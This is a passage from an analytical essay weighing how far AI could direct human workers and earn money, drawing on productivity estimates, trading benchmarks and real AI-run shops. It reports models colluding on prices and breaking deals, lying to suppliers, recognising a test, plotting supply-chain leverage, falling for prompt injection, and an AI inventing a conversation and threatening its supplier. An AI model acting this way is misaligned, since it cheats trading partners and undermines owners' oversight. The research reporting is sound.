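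AI-directed human labour comes first because it needs no new robotics. A worker could wear a phone with a camera and microphone, and an AI would watch the work and give advice on the spot. With data from everyone in a factory, the AI could also improve the whole production process, or coordinate many people on a complicated project. This is a one-off gain rather than continuing growth, since people can only work so efficiently.

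The estimate multiplies three factors:

- More productive workers contribute a factor of 2. Labourers in the US earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and studies of output within single firms suggest that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one.
- Better-run organisations contribute a factor of 3, because top firms are about three times as productive as the mean.
- More manual workers contribute another 2, as people whose office jobs AI has taken over move into physical work. Forethought gives no data for this one and says only that it "could easily be another 2X".

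The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10.

The extra manual workers would be available only if AI had already made most office work worthless. Even then, doubling the manual workforce would be hard, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide. To hire more workers in today's economy, an AI has to outbid their current employers.

### The same number of machines

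Multiplying the factors assumes that four times as much labour yields four times as much output. That would be roughly right if the number of trucks, presses and factory buildings also quadrupled. But AI can start giving advice much sooner than anyone can build a factory, so the number of machines and buildings would stay about the same at first.

Economists usually estimate output with a production function, a formula that relates output to machines and labour. The most common one is *Y* = *A* × *K*⁰·⁴ × *L*⁰·⁶, where *Y* is output, *K* is machines and buildings, *L* is labour and *A* is how well the firm combines them. The exponent on labour is the share of income that goes to workers, here 60%. If *K* doesn't change and *L* rises fourfold (twice as many workers, each twice as good), output rises by a factor of 4⁰·⁶, or about 2.3. If better organisation also triples *A*, the factor is about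 6.9.

In this formula, people can replace machines fairly easily. Its elasticity of substitution is 1, meaning that when labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to machines, firms use 1% more labour per machine. The true figure is probably lower in much of industry, where extra workers often add little without extra machines, as with a second driver for a truck already on the road. With an elasticity of 0.5, and with machines and labour both starting at 1, the formula becomes *Y* = *A* ÷ (0.4/*K* + 0.6/*L*). A fourfold rise in labour then multiplies output by 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.15), or about 1.8, and better organisation brings the total to about 5.5. Even unlimited labour would raise output only 2.5 times before the gain from organisation, because the number of machines would limit production.

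Running the machines for longer partly solves this problem. Many workshops are empty at night, so new workers could staff a second shift. If every machine ran for twice as many hours, the total would recover to around 9. But chip plants and refineries already run day and night, and they matter more to an AI than most workshops do.

### How much better the best are

To get the factor of 2 for better workers, Davidson and Hadshar assumed that output in mostly manual jobs follows a bell curve and looked at workers three standard deviations above the mean. Such workers produce 1.6 times the average according to one study and 1.9 times according to another.

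David Manheim objected on social media that the assumption of a bell curve determines the result. If the distribution has a fat tail, so that extreme performers are much more common than a bell curve implies, the best workers could be many times better than average, and the estimate would be too low. Manheim conceded that most studies measure kinds of performance that cannot have a fat tail, such as work on an assembly line, where nobody can work much faster than the line. Benjamin Todd replied that studies normally find a bell curve for output, and find a clearly skewed distribution only in fairly elite knowledge work. He added that the true spread might still be wider, because nobody measures effects such as a worker's influence on team morale.

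A fat tail in worker productivity raises the estimate only if AI can pass on what makes the best workers so productive. AI can easily tell workers through an earpiece which job to do next, but it can't easily give them manual skills such as a steady hand that way.

The factor of 3 for organisation is probably too high. A firm can look productive because it has newer machines, which better advice doesn't supply. It can also look productive because it charges higher prices, since studies often measure output by sales when firms make different goods. Davidson and Hadshar partly allowed for equipment by raising the average firm two standard deviations instead of three. The papers they used then gave factors from 1.7 to 3.7. If equipment and prices explain half of a threefold gap in proportional terms, the factor for organisation is √3, or about 1.7.

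Productive firms also tend to be large, so many people already work in them. Suppose that ordinary firms make one unit per worker, the best make three, and the best already employ a third of all workers. Average output is then about 1.67 units per worker, and bringing everyone up to three would multiply total output by only 1.8.

The table shows how much each of these assumptions changes the result. Apart from the second row, it holds machines and their hours fixed.

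| Assumption | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's three factors | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| The same, with machines running twice as many hours | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| Better workers worth 4 instead of 2 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Better organisation worth 1.7 instead of 3 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| No office workers switch to manual work | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| No switch, and organisation worth 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

Tenfold is therefore near the top of the plausible range, and threefold to sixfold is easier to defend. Even a threefold increase would be very large, since an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 37 years to triple.

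Much of the gain comes from organisation. A factory's manager can reorganise the factory, but a customer who orders parts from it can't. So an AI that only buys finished goods would miss much of the gain Davidson and Hadshar describe, unless it persuaded its suppliers to let it run their workshops.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) supports the assumption that machines would be scarce. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what each industry buys from every other to estimate how production would change if AI able to do all human mental work arrived today. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, the prices of physical goods would rise, and more people might crowd into factories during the boom. Overall production would take several years to double. This result suggests that the shortage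 of machines would last for years, although Binder assumed that production methods stayed as they were in 2017 and so left out any gain from directing workers better.

Binder's faster estimate, a doubling about every year, is for an economy that needs no human labour. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

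### What guidance has added so far

Companies and hospitals already use AI to guide people who work with their hands, and the measured gains in speed are much smaller than a doubling. In the largest trial, at the US grocery delivery company Instacart, researchers randomly assigned some of nearly 6,000 shoppers in about 160 stores to receive AI directions to the products on their lists. INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) reports that picking speed rose by 3.29% and productivity by 3.16%, while refunds fell by 3.83%. Less experienced shoppers relied on the directions more but didn't consistently do better, while experienced shoppers were better at combining the advice with their own judgement.

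*AI, Skill, and Productivity* (Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2022) found almost the reverse among Japanese taxi drivers using an app that suggested routes where it predicted many customers. Only low-skilled drivers gained, which narrowed the gap between them and high-skilled drivers by 14%. The University of Tokyo puts the gain for low-skilled drivers at 7%. The results probably differ from those of the shopping study because of what the software replaced. Predicting where customers will be is a large part of what makes a taxi driver good, so the app gave weak drivers the skill they lacked. Finding the right shelf is a smaller part of shopping for a stranger, who may also want ripe avocados and sensible substitutes for sold-out items.

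Doubling a worker's output would take about 22 successive improvements of the size found at Instacart, or ten of the size found for low-skilled taxi drivers. But each tool advised on only one decision and had no camera view of the work, so these results are weak evidence about an AI that could see and comment on everything a worker did.

Medical ultrasound comes closer to that, because the software tells the operator how to move the probe. Wright, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, studied ten people in rural Australia, mostly nurses, who had never scanned a heart. After online lessons and about a day of practical training, they scanned 181 patients with AI guidance. They got usable images from beside the breastbone in 72% of patients, from the tip of the heart in 55%, and from both positions in 81 patients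 (45%). Operators did better after their first ten scans, but that effect disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between operators, so the improvement may reflect who did most of the scanning.

An earlier trial with different software had gone much better. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (2025), an expert and an AI-guided novice each scanned the same 240 patients. Five cardiologists, who didn't know who had done each scan, found no significant difference in what the scans let them assess. Automatic recording seems to have mattered a great deal, since 99.7% of the clips the software recorded automatically were usable, compared with only 40.5% of those novices recorded manually.

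Neither trial included a group of novices who worked without AI. *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices in Performing Focused Assessment* (2023) included such a group in its test of scans for injuries. 84% of scans were acceptable with guidance and 68% without it, but guided operators took longer.

Together, these studies suggest that guidance is better at enabling beginners to do the work than at speeding up trained workers. That would widen the pool of people an AI employer could hire, and it is consistent with Forethought's picture of office workers moving into manual jobs. But the studies give little support to the idea that the average experienced worker would soon produce twice as much.

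Long and unfamiliar work is harder to guide. In Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on a series of practical tasks. Half could use the best language models of mid-2025, and the rest had only the ordinary internet. About 5% of the model group completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of the internet group, but the difference was not significant. The model group tended to get further through the individual steps, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

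The models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the result doesn't settle what AI can do now. The participants also had to know what to ask. They typed questions and sometimes uploaded photographs, whereas an AI directing the work would watch continuously and interrupt when something went wrong.

### A thousand people, or tens of millions

The number of people an AI would need matters as much as how productive they are. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk between Timothy B. Lee and Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluator METR, touches on this number. Lee and Cotra were mainly forecasting "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems with enough factories, mines and robots to keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra thought this more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years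 and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra then proposed an easier target, in which a thousand unskilled people wearing head cameras and earpieces keep an AI population going by following its directions. Lee agreed that something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra explained that she had in mind millions of robots, with a few thousand humans for the jobs the robots couldn't do, but Lee still disagreed.

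Lee's reason was geography. If the AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't. The same goes for logging, climbing telephone poles and pulling cable through crawl spaces. Machines may do 99% of each job, but the remaining 1% is scattered over the world, so a thousand people in one town can't do it. Lee wasn't sure whether the total number of people needed was in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

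This also limits Binder's argument that if humans still have to handle one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because automation frees people from the other 19. The calculation holds if the freed workers can move to the remaining tasks, but a cleaner in Manila could not immediately start work at the mine.

However, an AI that buys copper doesn't need its own employee in Chile, because the mining company already has one and the price of the copper covers his wages. Lee's count is the number of people whose work an AI depends on. The AI would have to hire and direct them itself only if the market stopped supplying it. Depending on tens of millions of people is therefore no obstacle to an AI that trades peacefully, but it is a serious one for an AI that tries to fight humanity, since those people would have to keep working through the conflict.

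Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She wanted researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how this number shrinks, because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to keep the systems running.

### Consent and know-how

Lee doubted that people would put up with an AI running their whole society through earpieces, and said he hoped they wouldn't. But people do accept instructions from software in ordinary jobs, where a company employs them and they can quit. For example, Amazon has given thousands of delivery drivers smart glasses that show directions and drop-off instructions, according to *Amazon deploys thousands of smart glasses to delivery drivers* (Garland, 2026).

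Workers may resist less dramatically than Lee imagined. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI narrows the productivity gap*, many of the less-skilled taxi drivers never used the app that would have helped them, and the researchers thought this might be because they were reluctant to adopt new technology. An employer can make a tool compulsory, but a worker who resents it can follow the instructions badly, and a remote buyer would have difficulty noticing.

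Lee also returned to the problem of unwritten knowledge. He imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared while the machines and textbooks remained, and thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answered that companies would already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, because automating a Taiwanese technician's work is profitable. Cotra also argued that more capable AIs would work it out for themselves by reading the textbooks and learning on the job through trial and error.

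Companies have started on the training. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) describes factory workers in India who wear cameras so that robots can learn from footage of their work. Video captures movements well, but it doesn't record how hard a hand presses or why a technician thought a machine sounded wrong. Lee also questioned how strong the incentive was at chip plants, where he assumed that machines already do most of the routine work. Cotra replied that demand for AI chips is outrunning supply, so anything that speeds up new plants is valuable.

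Trial and error works better when mistakes do little damage. An AI can make many attempts at packing boxes, but far fewer in a chip plant, where an error can ruin weeks of production. The AI could instead hire technicians who already have the knowledge, but then Cotra's thousand unskilled people would not be enough.

### The wage bill

Suppose a worker costs $15,000 a year, which is well below American pay but above the average in many poorer countries. A thousand workers would then cost $15 million a year, one million would cost $15 billion, and thirty million would cost $450 billion. At the $40,000 a year that Forethought uses for an American manual worker, thirty million would cost $1.2 trillion.

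Walmart, one of the world's largest companies by sales, takes in roughly $700 billion a year and employs about 2.1 million people. Thirty million workers at $15,000 a year each would cost nearly two-thirds of that revenue. But Walmart spends most of its revenue on the goods it sells and keeps about $20 billion as profit, enough to pay about 1.3 million of these workers. A very successful company could therefore pay a million people out of its profits, but no company could support thirty million unless their work brought in enough money to cover what they cost.

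Ordinary employees' work pays for itself because their employer sells what they make. An AI that ran competitive factories could therefore use its sales revenue to hire more workers, as any manufacturer does. It would struggle to pay for people whose output it kept, such as builders of its own data centres or weapons, because their wages would have to come from profits made elsewhere.

The workers also need buildings and machines. In the figures Forethought uses for American manufacturing, each dollar of yearly output requires about two dollars' worth of them. If wages are 60% of output, a million workers paid $15,000 a year produce $25 billion a year and need about $50 billion of buildings and machines. Thirty million workers need about $1.5 trillion, although low-wage factories often manage with less. The AI could rent some of this, but relying on specialised equipment owned by others would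 expose it to hold-up.

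## Benchmark tests of AI earning and trading

An AI would need an income before it could hire a million people. Several benchmarks (standardised tests for comparing AI models) measure skills it could use to earn one, such as freelance work, shopkeeping and bargaining. Scores have risen fast, but the testers always provide something that an AI trading on its own would have to get for itself, such as a client or a bank account.

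### Work that a client has already ordered

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do work that clients pay freelancers for. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI gets the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The AI succeeds if most of them think that a reasonable client would accept its work and that it is at least as good as the professional's.

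In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Many of the failures were basic. About 18% of the AIs' deliverables had corrupted or unusable files, and some videos were far too short, such as one that ran eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes.

By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 15.8% on the index, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The center developed the index with the data company Scale AI. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 41.3%, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

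A better setup probably explains part of the increase. The center gave the newer models a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI that criticised the work before submission. Long projects don't seem to be a particular obstacle, since success rates were no lower on projects that took professionals longer.

Scores also depend on who judges the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators passed 6.3%. One project called for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and a realistic picture of it. GPT-5.5's model was crude, but it supplied a good-looking picture from an image generator. Anyone who didn't open the model would have missed how crude it was, and the center found that AI judges are bad at operating the software needed to open it. An AI that hired other AIs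 would have the same trouble checking their work.

An AI can complete some projects successfully and still lose money overall. The 240 projects were worth an average of about $600, and the center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If an AI spent the full $150 every time and clients paid only for work they accepted, it would have to succeed on a quarter of its projects to break even. Fable 5 would lose money at its 15.8% success rate, while Fable 5.2 would make about $98 per attempt at 41.3%.

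That assumes the AI succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. Manus's six successes were worth only $1,720 in total, an average of $287. At that price, even Fable 5.2 would lose just over $30 per attempt, though it could do better by turning down jobs it was likely to fail.

### Finding customers

Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and the AIs did not have to compete for projects. In a real market, a client has to find a freelancer and decide to trust them before any work starts.

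In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test from December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each thought up and started five businesses and tried to make a profit from real customers. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the AIs had $1,000 for each business and no human help. They had to deliver within 24 hours and offer something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

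All 15 businesses lost money. Between them they made 12 sales and lost $2,742 of their $15,000. Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 of the sales but lost $203 each on average. GPT-6.2 Astra's businesses sold nothing but came first because they spent little and lost only $89 each on average.

Three days is a very short time to judge a business, and the rules banned unsolicited approaches to customers, which is how many new firms get their first orders. Still, Fable 5.2 can complete 41% of the freelance projects it is given, but its businesses averaged about two sales each. For now, finding customers looks like a bigger obstacle than doing the work. The AIs didn't have to arrange their own banking, because every business came with a US bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments.

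### Competition between copies

An AI that finds customers may still earn little if other people can rent the same AI. Suppose clients order 1,000 logos a month from human designers at $200 each, and one company gets an AI that makes an acceptable logo for $20 of computing. The company charges $190, wins all the orders and keeps $170 on each.

Now suppose nine other companies rent the same AI. Each can win orders by slightly undercutting the rest, which is profitable while the price stays above $20. Suppose the price settles at $25, and the cheaper logos attract enough new clients to raise orders to 8,000 a month.

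| | One company has the AI | Ten companies have it |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a logo | $190 | $25 |
| Income per logo after computing | $170 | $5 |
| Logos sold per company each month | 1,000 | 800 |
| Monthly income per company | $170,000 | $4,000 |

Each company now does four-fifths as much work as the first company did alone, for about a fortieth of the income. Most of the benefit goes to the clients. Running more copies wouldn't help, because the ten companies can already make every logo that anyone wants at that price. Karnofsky's several hundred million copies would face the same limit.

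Mazeika and colleagues track a similar effect, "autoflation", which is the percentage by which the total cost of the 240 projects falls if each client uses the cheapest method that works, human or AI. But they calculate the money an AI "earned" from the human price, which overstates what it could charge once clients had several AIs to choose from.

An AI could escape this competition if it were better than any model its rivals could rent, or if it had a reputation that clients would pay extra for. The ten companies could also agree to keep charging $190. Each would then sell 100 logos and make $17,000 a month, over four times as much as in the price war. But a company that broke the agreement and charged $189 could take nearly all the orders and make almost $169,000, at least until the others noticed.

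### A vending machine and its rivals

AI models face the same temptation in one version of a simulated vending business. The basic version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives an AI $500 and a simulated year to make money from a vending machine in San Francisco. The AI searches for wholesalers, emails them orders, sets prices, restocks the machine and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance.

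Petersson (2025) presented *Vending-Bench*, an earlier version from February 2025, partly as a test of whether models can acquire capital, which an AI would need in many scenarios of dangerous AI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs in which it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or fell into "meltdown" loops from which it rarely recovered.

Later models are much steadier. In February 2026 Futurism reported an average balance of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench 2, and by September GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515. A good strategy could make roughly $63,000.

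The balance doesn't include the cost of running the AI. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts this cost at $810 a year for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, whose balance averaged $14,428. Subtracting that cost and the initial $500 leaves a gain of about $14,200 for GPT-6 Astra and about $13,800 for GPT-6 Sol, so both models earned far more in the simulation than they cost to run.

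But the AI's instructions give it a job at a company called Vendings and Stuff, where it acts for an owner from the first day. It already has an email address, a storeroom, a machine and an account that receives card payments. The program also simulates the customers, whose purchases depend on things like the price, the weather and the day of the week. A good score is therefore evidence that an AI can manage stock and suppliers for months, but not that it could set up the business.

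Another problem is that a model may recognise the test. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. It had worked out that it was being tested and remembered the paper describing the test, including the fact that each product had a set price elasticity. It took a supplier's closure for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. A model that suspects its suppliers are fake may behave quite differently with real ones, so its score could be too high or too low.

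In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several AIs run machines at the same location. Andon Labs had three models play four games against each other. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, 27% less than it made alone. Grok 4.7 made 25% less and Claude Opus 5.5 made 12% less. Four games are not many, but all three models made less when competing, as expected from the logo example, even with only three sellers.

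Some models responded to competition by fixing prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a round of the Arena in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 (Reece, 2026). When the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

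Models differ a lot in how readily they collude. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price-fixing in the Arena, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

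These results bear on whether AIs in different companies would work together against humans, which Karnofsky's argument requires. They show that AIs will sometimes look for such agreements without being told to, and that an agreement can fail for the same reason human cartels do. But each model was trying to maximise its own bank balance. Copies of one model that shared an aim beyond the game would have less reason to undercut each other, and the Arena doesn't test that case.

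Models also lied to their suppliers. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another wholesaler that it paid $1.00, and the wholesaler matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that its suppliers had forgotten to charge for. GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest score, so lying wasn't necessary for success. Lying might also hurt a business more in real trade, since suppliers talk to each other and can refuse further orders.

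Fable 5 had a plan more relevant to control, which was to become a competitor's wholesaler so that it could dictate his prices. It wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". This is hold-up used as a strategy, with the AI as the supplier.

### Choosing a seller

An AI also has to spend its money well. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Microsoft researchers, describes a simulated market in which AIs acting for customers order from AIs acting for restaurants and contractors. An order has value only if it meets all of the customer's requirements, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating. That value is twice the average price of the items, and the customer's gain is the value minus the price paid.

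When the software showed buyers only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With a more realistic search, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few sellers, however many they could see.

They also tended to accept the first offer they received. First offers won 60–100% of the time and third offers hardly ever did, so a quick reply mattered far more than a good price. This weakens the argument that AI will get better deals because it can cheaply ask hundreds of workshops for quotes, since the AI would have to wait for those quotes and compare them.

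The problem is probably fixable. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Bansal and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning when they tested the effect of extra choice. A company could also give its AI a simple rule, such as collecting quotes until Friday and then picking the best.

Dishonest sellers are a more serious threat. In some runs, a restaurant's description contained fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about food poisoning at its rivals. In others, it contained text disguised as instructions to the buyer's AI (prompt injection). These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the cheating seller. This would be a bigger risk for an AI acting for itself than for a company, because the AI couldn't sue to get the money back.

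Every transaction in this market ends with payment, so the experiment tests how well an AI picks a seller but not whether it can manage one afterwards. Nobody delivers faulty goods, makes a mould for one customer or asks for better terms halfway through the job.

### Bargaining over real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining with real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a $100 budget. Their AIs then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without asking for approval. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees met to exchange the goods, and one received a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned.

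The company also ran three trial versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, or 12–13% of the average price of about $20. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Employees who told their AI to bargain hard didn't get significantly better prices.

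An advantage of 12% would be worth a lot to a trader with a large turnover, but it depends on the other side having a weaker model. When Opus was the seller, the average price was $24.18 with a Haiku buyer and $18.63 with an Opus buyer. Suppliers can rent good models too, so an AI could keep this advantage only if it was better than any model on the market.

The setting was also unusually safe because the buyers and sellers were colleagues who had volunteered, and they had little reason to worry about fraud or non-delivery. An AI dealing with strangers would have to use some of its gains to cover inspections, deposits and bad debts.

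People with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, compared with 4.05 for deals by Opus. Of the 28 employees who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results.

This bears on whether owners can supervise an AI that trades for them. The employees were selling their own things and saw the results of all four runs side by side, but many still couldn't tell which AI had bargained better. A company's managers know much less about most of what it buys and usually see only the deal their AI made, so they would find it even harder to notice if the AI favoured a supplier.

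## Real businesses run by AI

Since 2025 a few AI systems have run real businesses. Andon Labs, which developed Vending-Bench, set up the best-documented ones, first an office shop and then a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. In each, the AI acts for an owner that provides the money, the premises and the legal identity. The trials therefore test whether an AI can earn money and manage people once it has those things, and they also show roughly how much work is left for the owner.

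### A fridge in an office

The first shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran it for about a month in spring 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius could search the web, choose stock, set prices, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack. It could also pay Andon Labs' staff by the hour to restock the fridge. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

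Claudius never dealt with an outside supplier, though. Its email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without making this clear to the AI. So the trial tested pricing and customer service more than purchasing.

Claudius was good at finding sellers of unusual goods, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it refused requests for dangerous ones. But it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up their cost and sold them at a loss. For a while it asked customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

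Claudius kept giving Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. If a can costs the shop $2 and normally sells for $3, a 25% discount cuts the profit from $1 to $0.25. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed with the criticism and announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

In one episode, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another company to do the restocking. It then promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal the next day, and Anthropic couldn't explain what had caused the episode. In business, the threat would matter more than the promise to deliver in person, because Claudius nearly dropped its only supplier of labour over a conversation it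 had invented.

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines and had tried six models. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts the machines' total sales at just over $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine before costs. People still checked nearly everything the models did.

### Procedures, and an AI boss

The office shop did much better in its second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the older model, and the business added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

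The newer models had better tools as well. The stock list now showed how much each item had cost, a real browser let Claudius compare suppliers, and payment links let it collect money before it ordered anything. Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to look up the price and delivery time before it answered a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its promised delivery times got longer, but both became realistic.

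Anthropic also installed a second AI, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and gifts by half. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic thought the shop might have started making money despite its chief executive. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. This is a problem for any plan in which copies of an AI supervise each other, because two copies are much less independent of each other than two human inspectors who have never met.

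Claudius still could not pay for anything itself. It had to check with a human before each purchase, so the people who did the buying deserve part of the credit for the shop's better results.

Colleagues also stopped several bad decisions. An engineer asked the shop to fix the price of a large quantity of onions for January. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere. The shop would pay the engineer the difference if the market price was above $0.65, and the engineer would pay the shop if it was below. At $0.80, for example, the shop would owe $60. A 1958 US law bans contracts like this, which are bets on the price of onions. Neither AI noticed the problem, but another employee did, and Cash cancelled the deal.

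When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to make that employee its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Someone had to tell it that it wasn't authorised to employ anyone. Another time, a customer claimed that an entire department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive. The people running the project had to take the job back from him. An AI acting for itself would have no such people to step in, so a stranger who talked his way into the job might keep it.

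Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test versions from both phases in their newsroom. The reporters talked the AI into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. Ordinary office workers wouldn't have tried so hard, but a business that trades with the public will eventually meet people who profit from cheating it, and they can reuse any trick that works on one machine on all the others.

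### A boutique in San Francisco

In April 2026, Andon Labs moved on to a harder business, a San Francisco shop called Andon Market. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and managed the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

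Luna chose the store's name, stock, prices and opening hours. It found painters on the review site Yelp and commissioned a mural. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people. It did not tell applicants at first that their manager would be an AI. One of the two hires accepted $24 an hour with no health benefits, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026).

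Luna showed that an AI with a credit card can get a shop fitted out and staffed, which Claudius never did, but it still made elementary mistakes. Moneywise reported that it failed to schedule any staff for the shop's second day. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that it tried to hire somebody in Afghanistan. Luna also expected to make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop did not make a profit in that time.

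The rent alone, about $7,500 a month, makes a profit difficult. Two full-time clerks at $24 an hour cost about $8,300 a month, which brings rent and wages to roughly $15,800. If the goods cost half their sale price, the shop has to sell about $31,600 a month, or over $1,000 a day, to cover these costs, not counting computing. It took in about $2,000 in its first few weeks.

By September the balance had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000. An SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and noted that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. That cost is surprisingly high, given that GPT-6 Astra ran a simulated business for a year for $810 in Vending-Bench 2. A real shop probably uses far more computing because the AI has to watch cameras, answer the phone and supervise staff all day.

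Even the $60,000 balance looks too high. Over five months, rent comes to $37,500 and one full-time clerk costs about $20,800, a total of over $58,000 before the shop buys any stock. Yet the balance fell by only $40,000, and sales were too low to explain the difference. Andon Labs almost certainly pays some of these bills from another account.

### Managing the clerks

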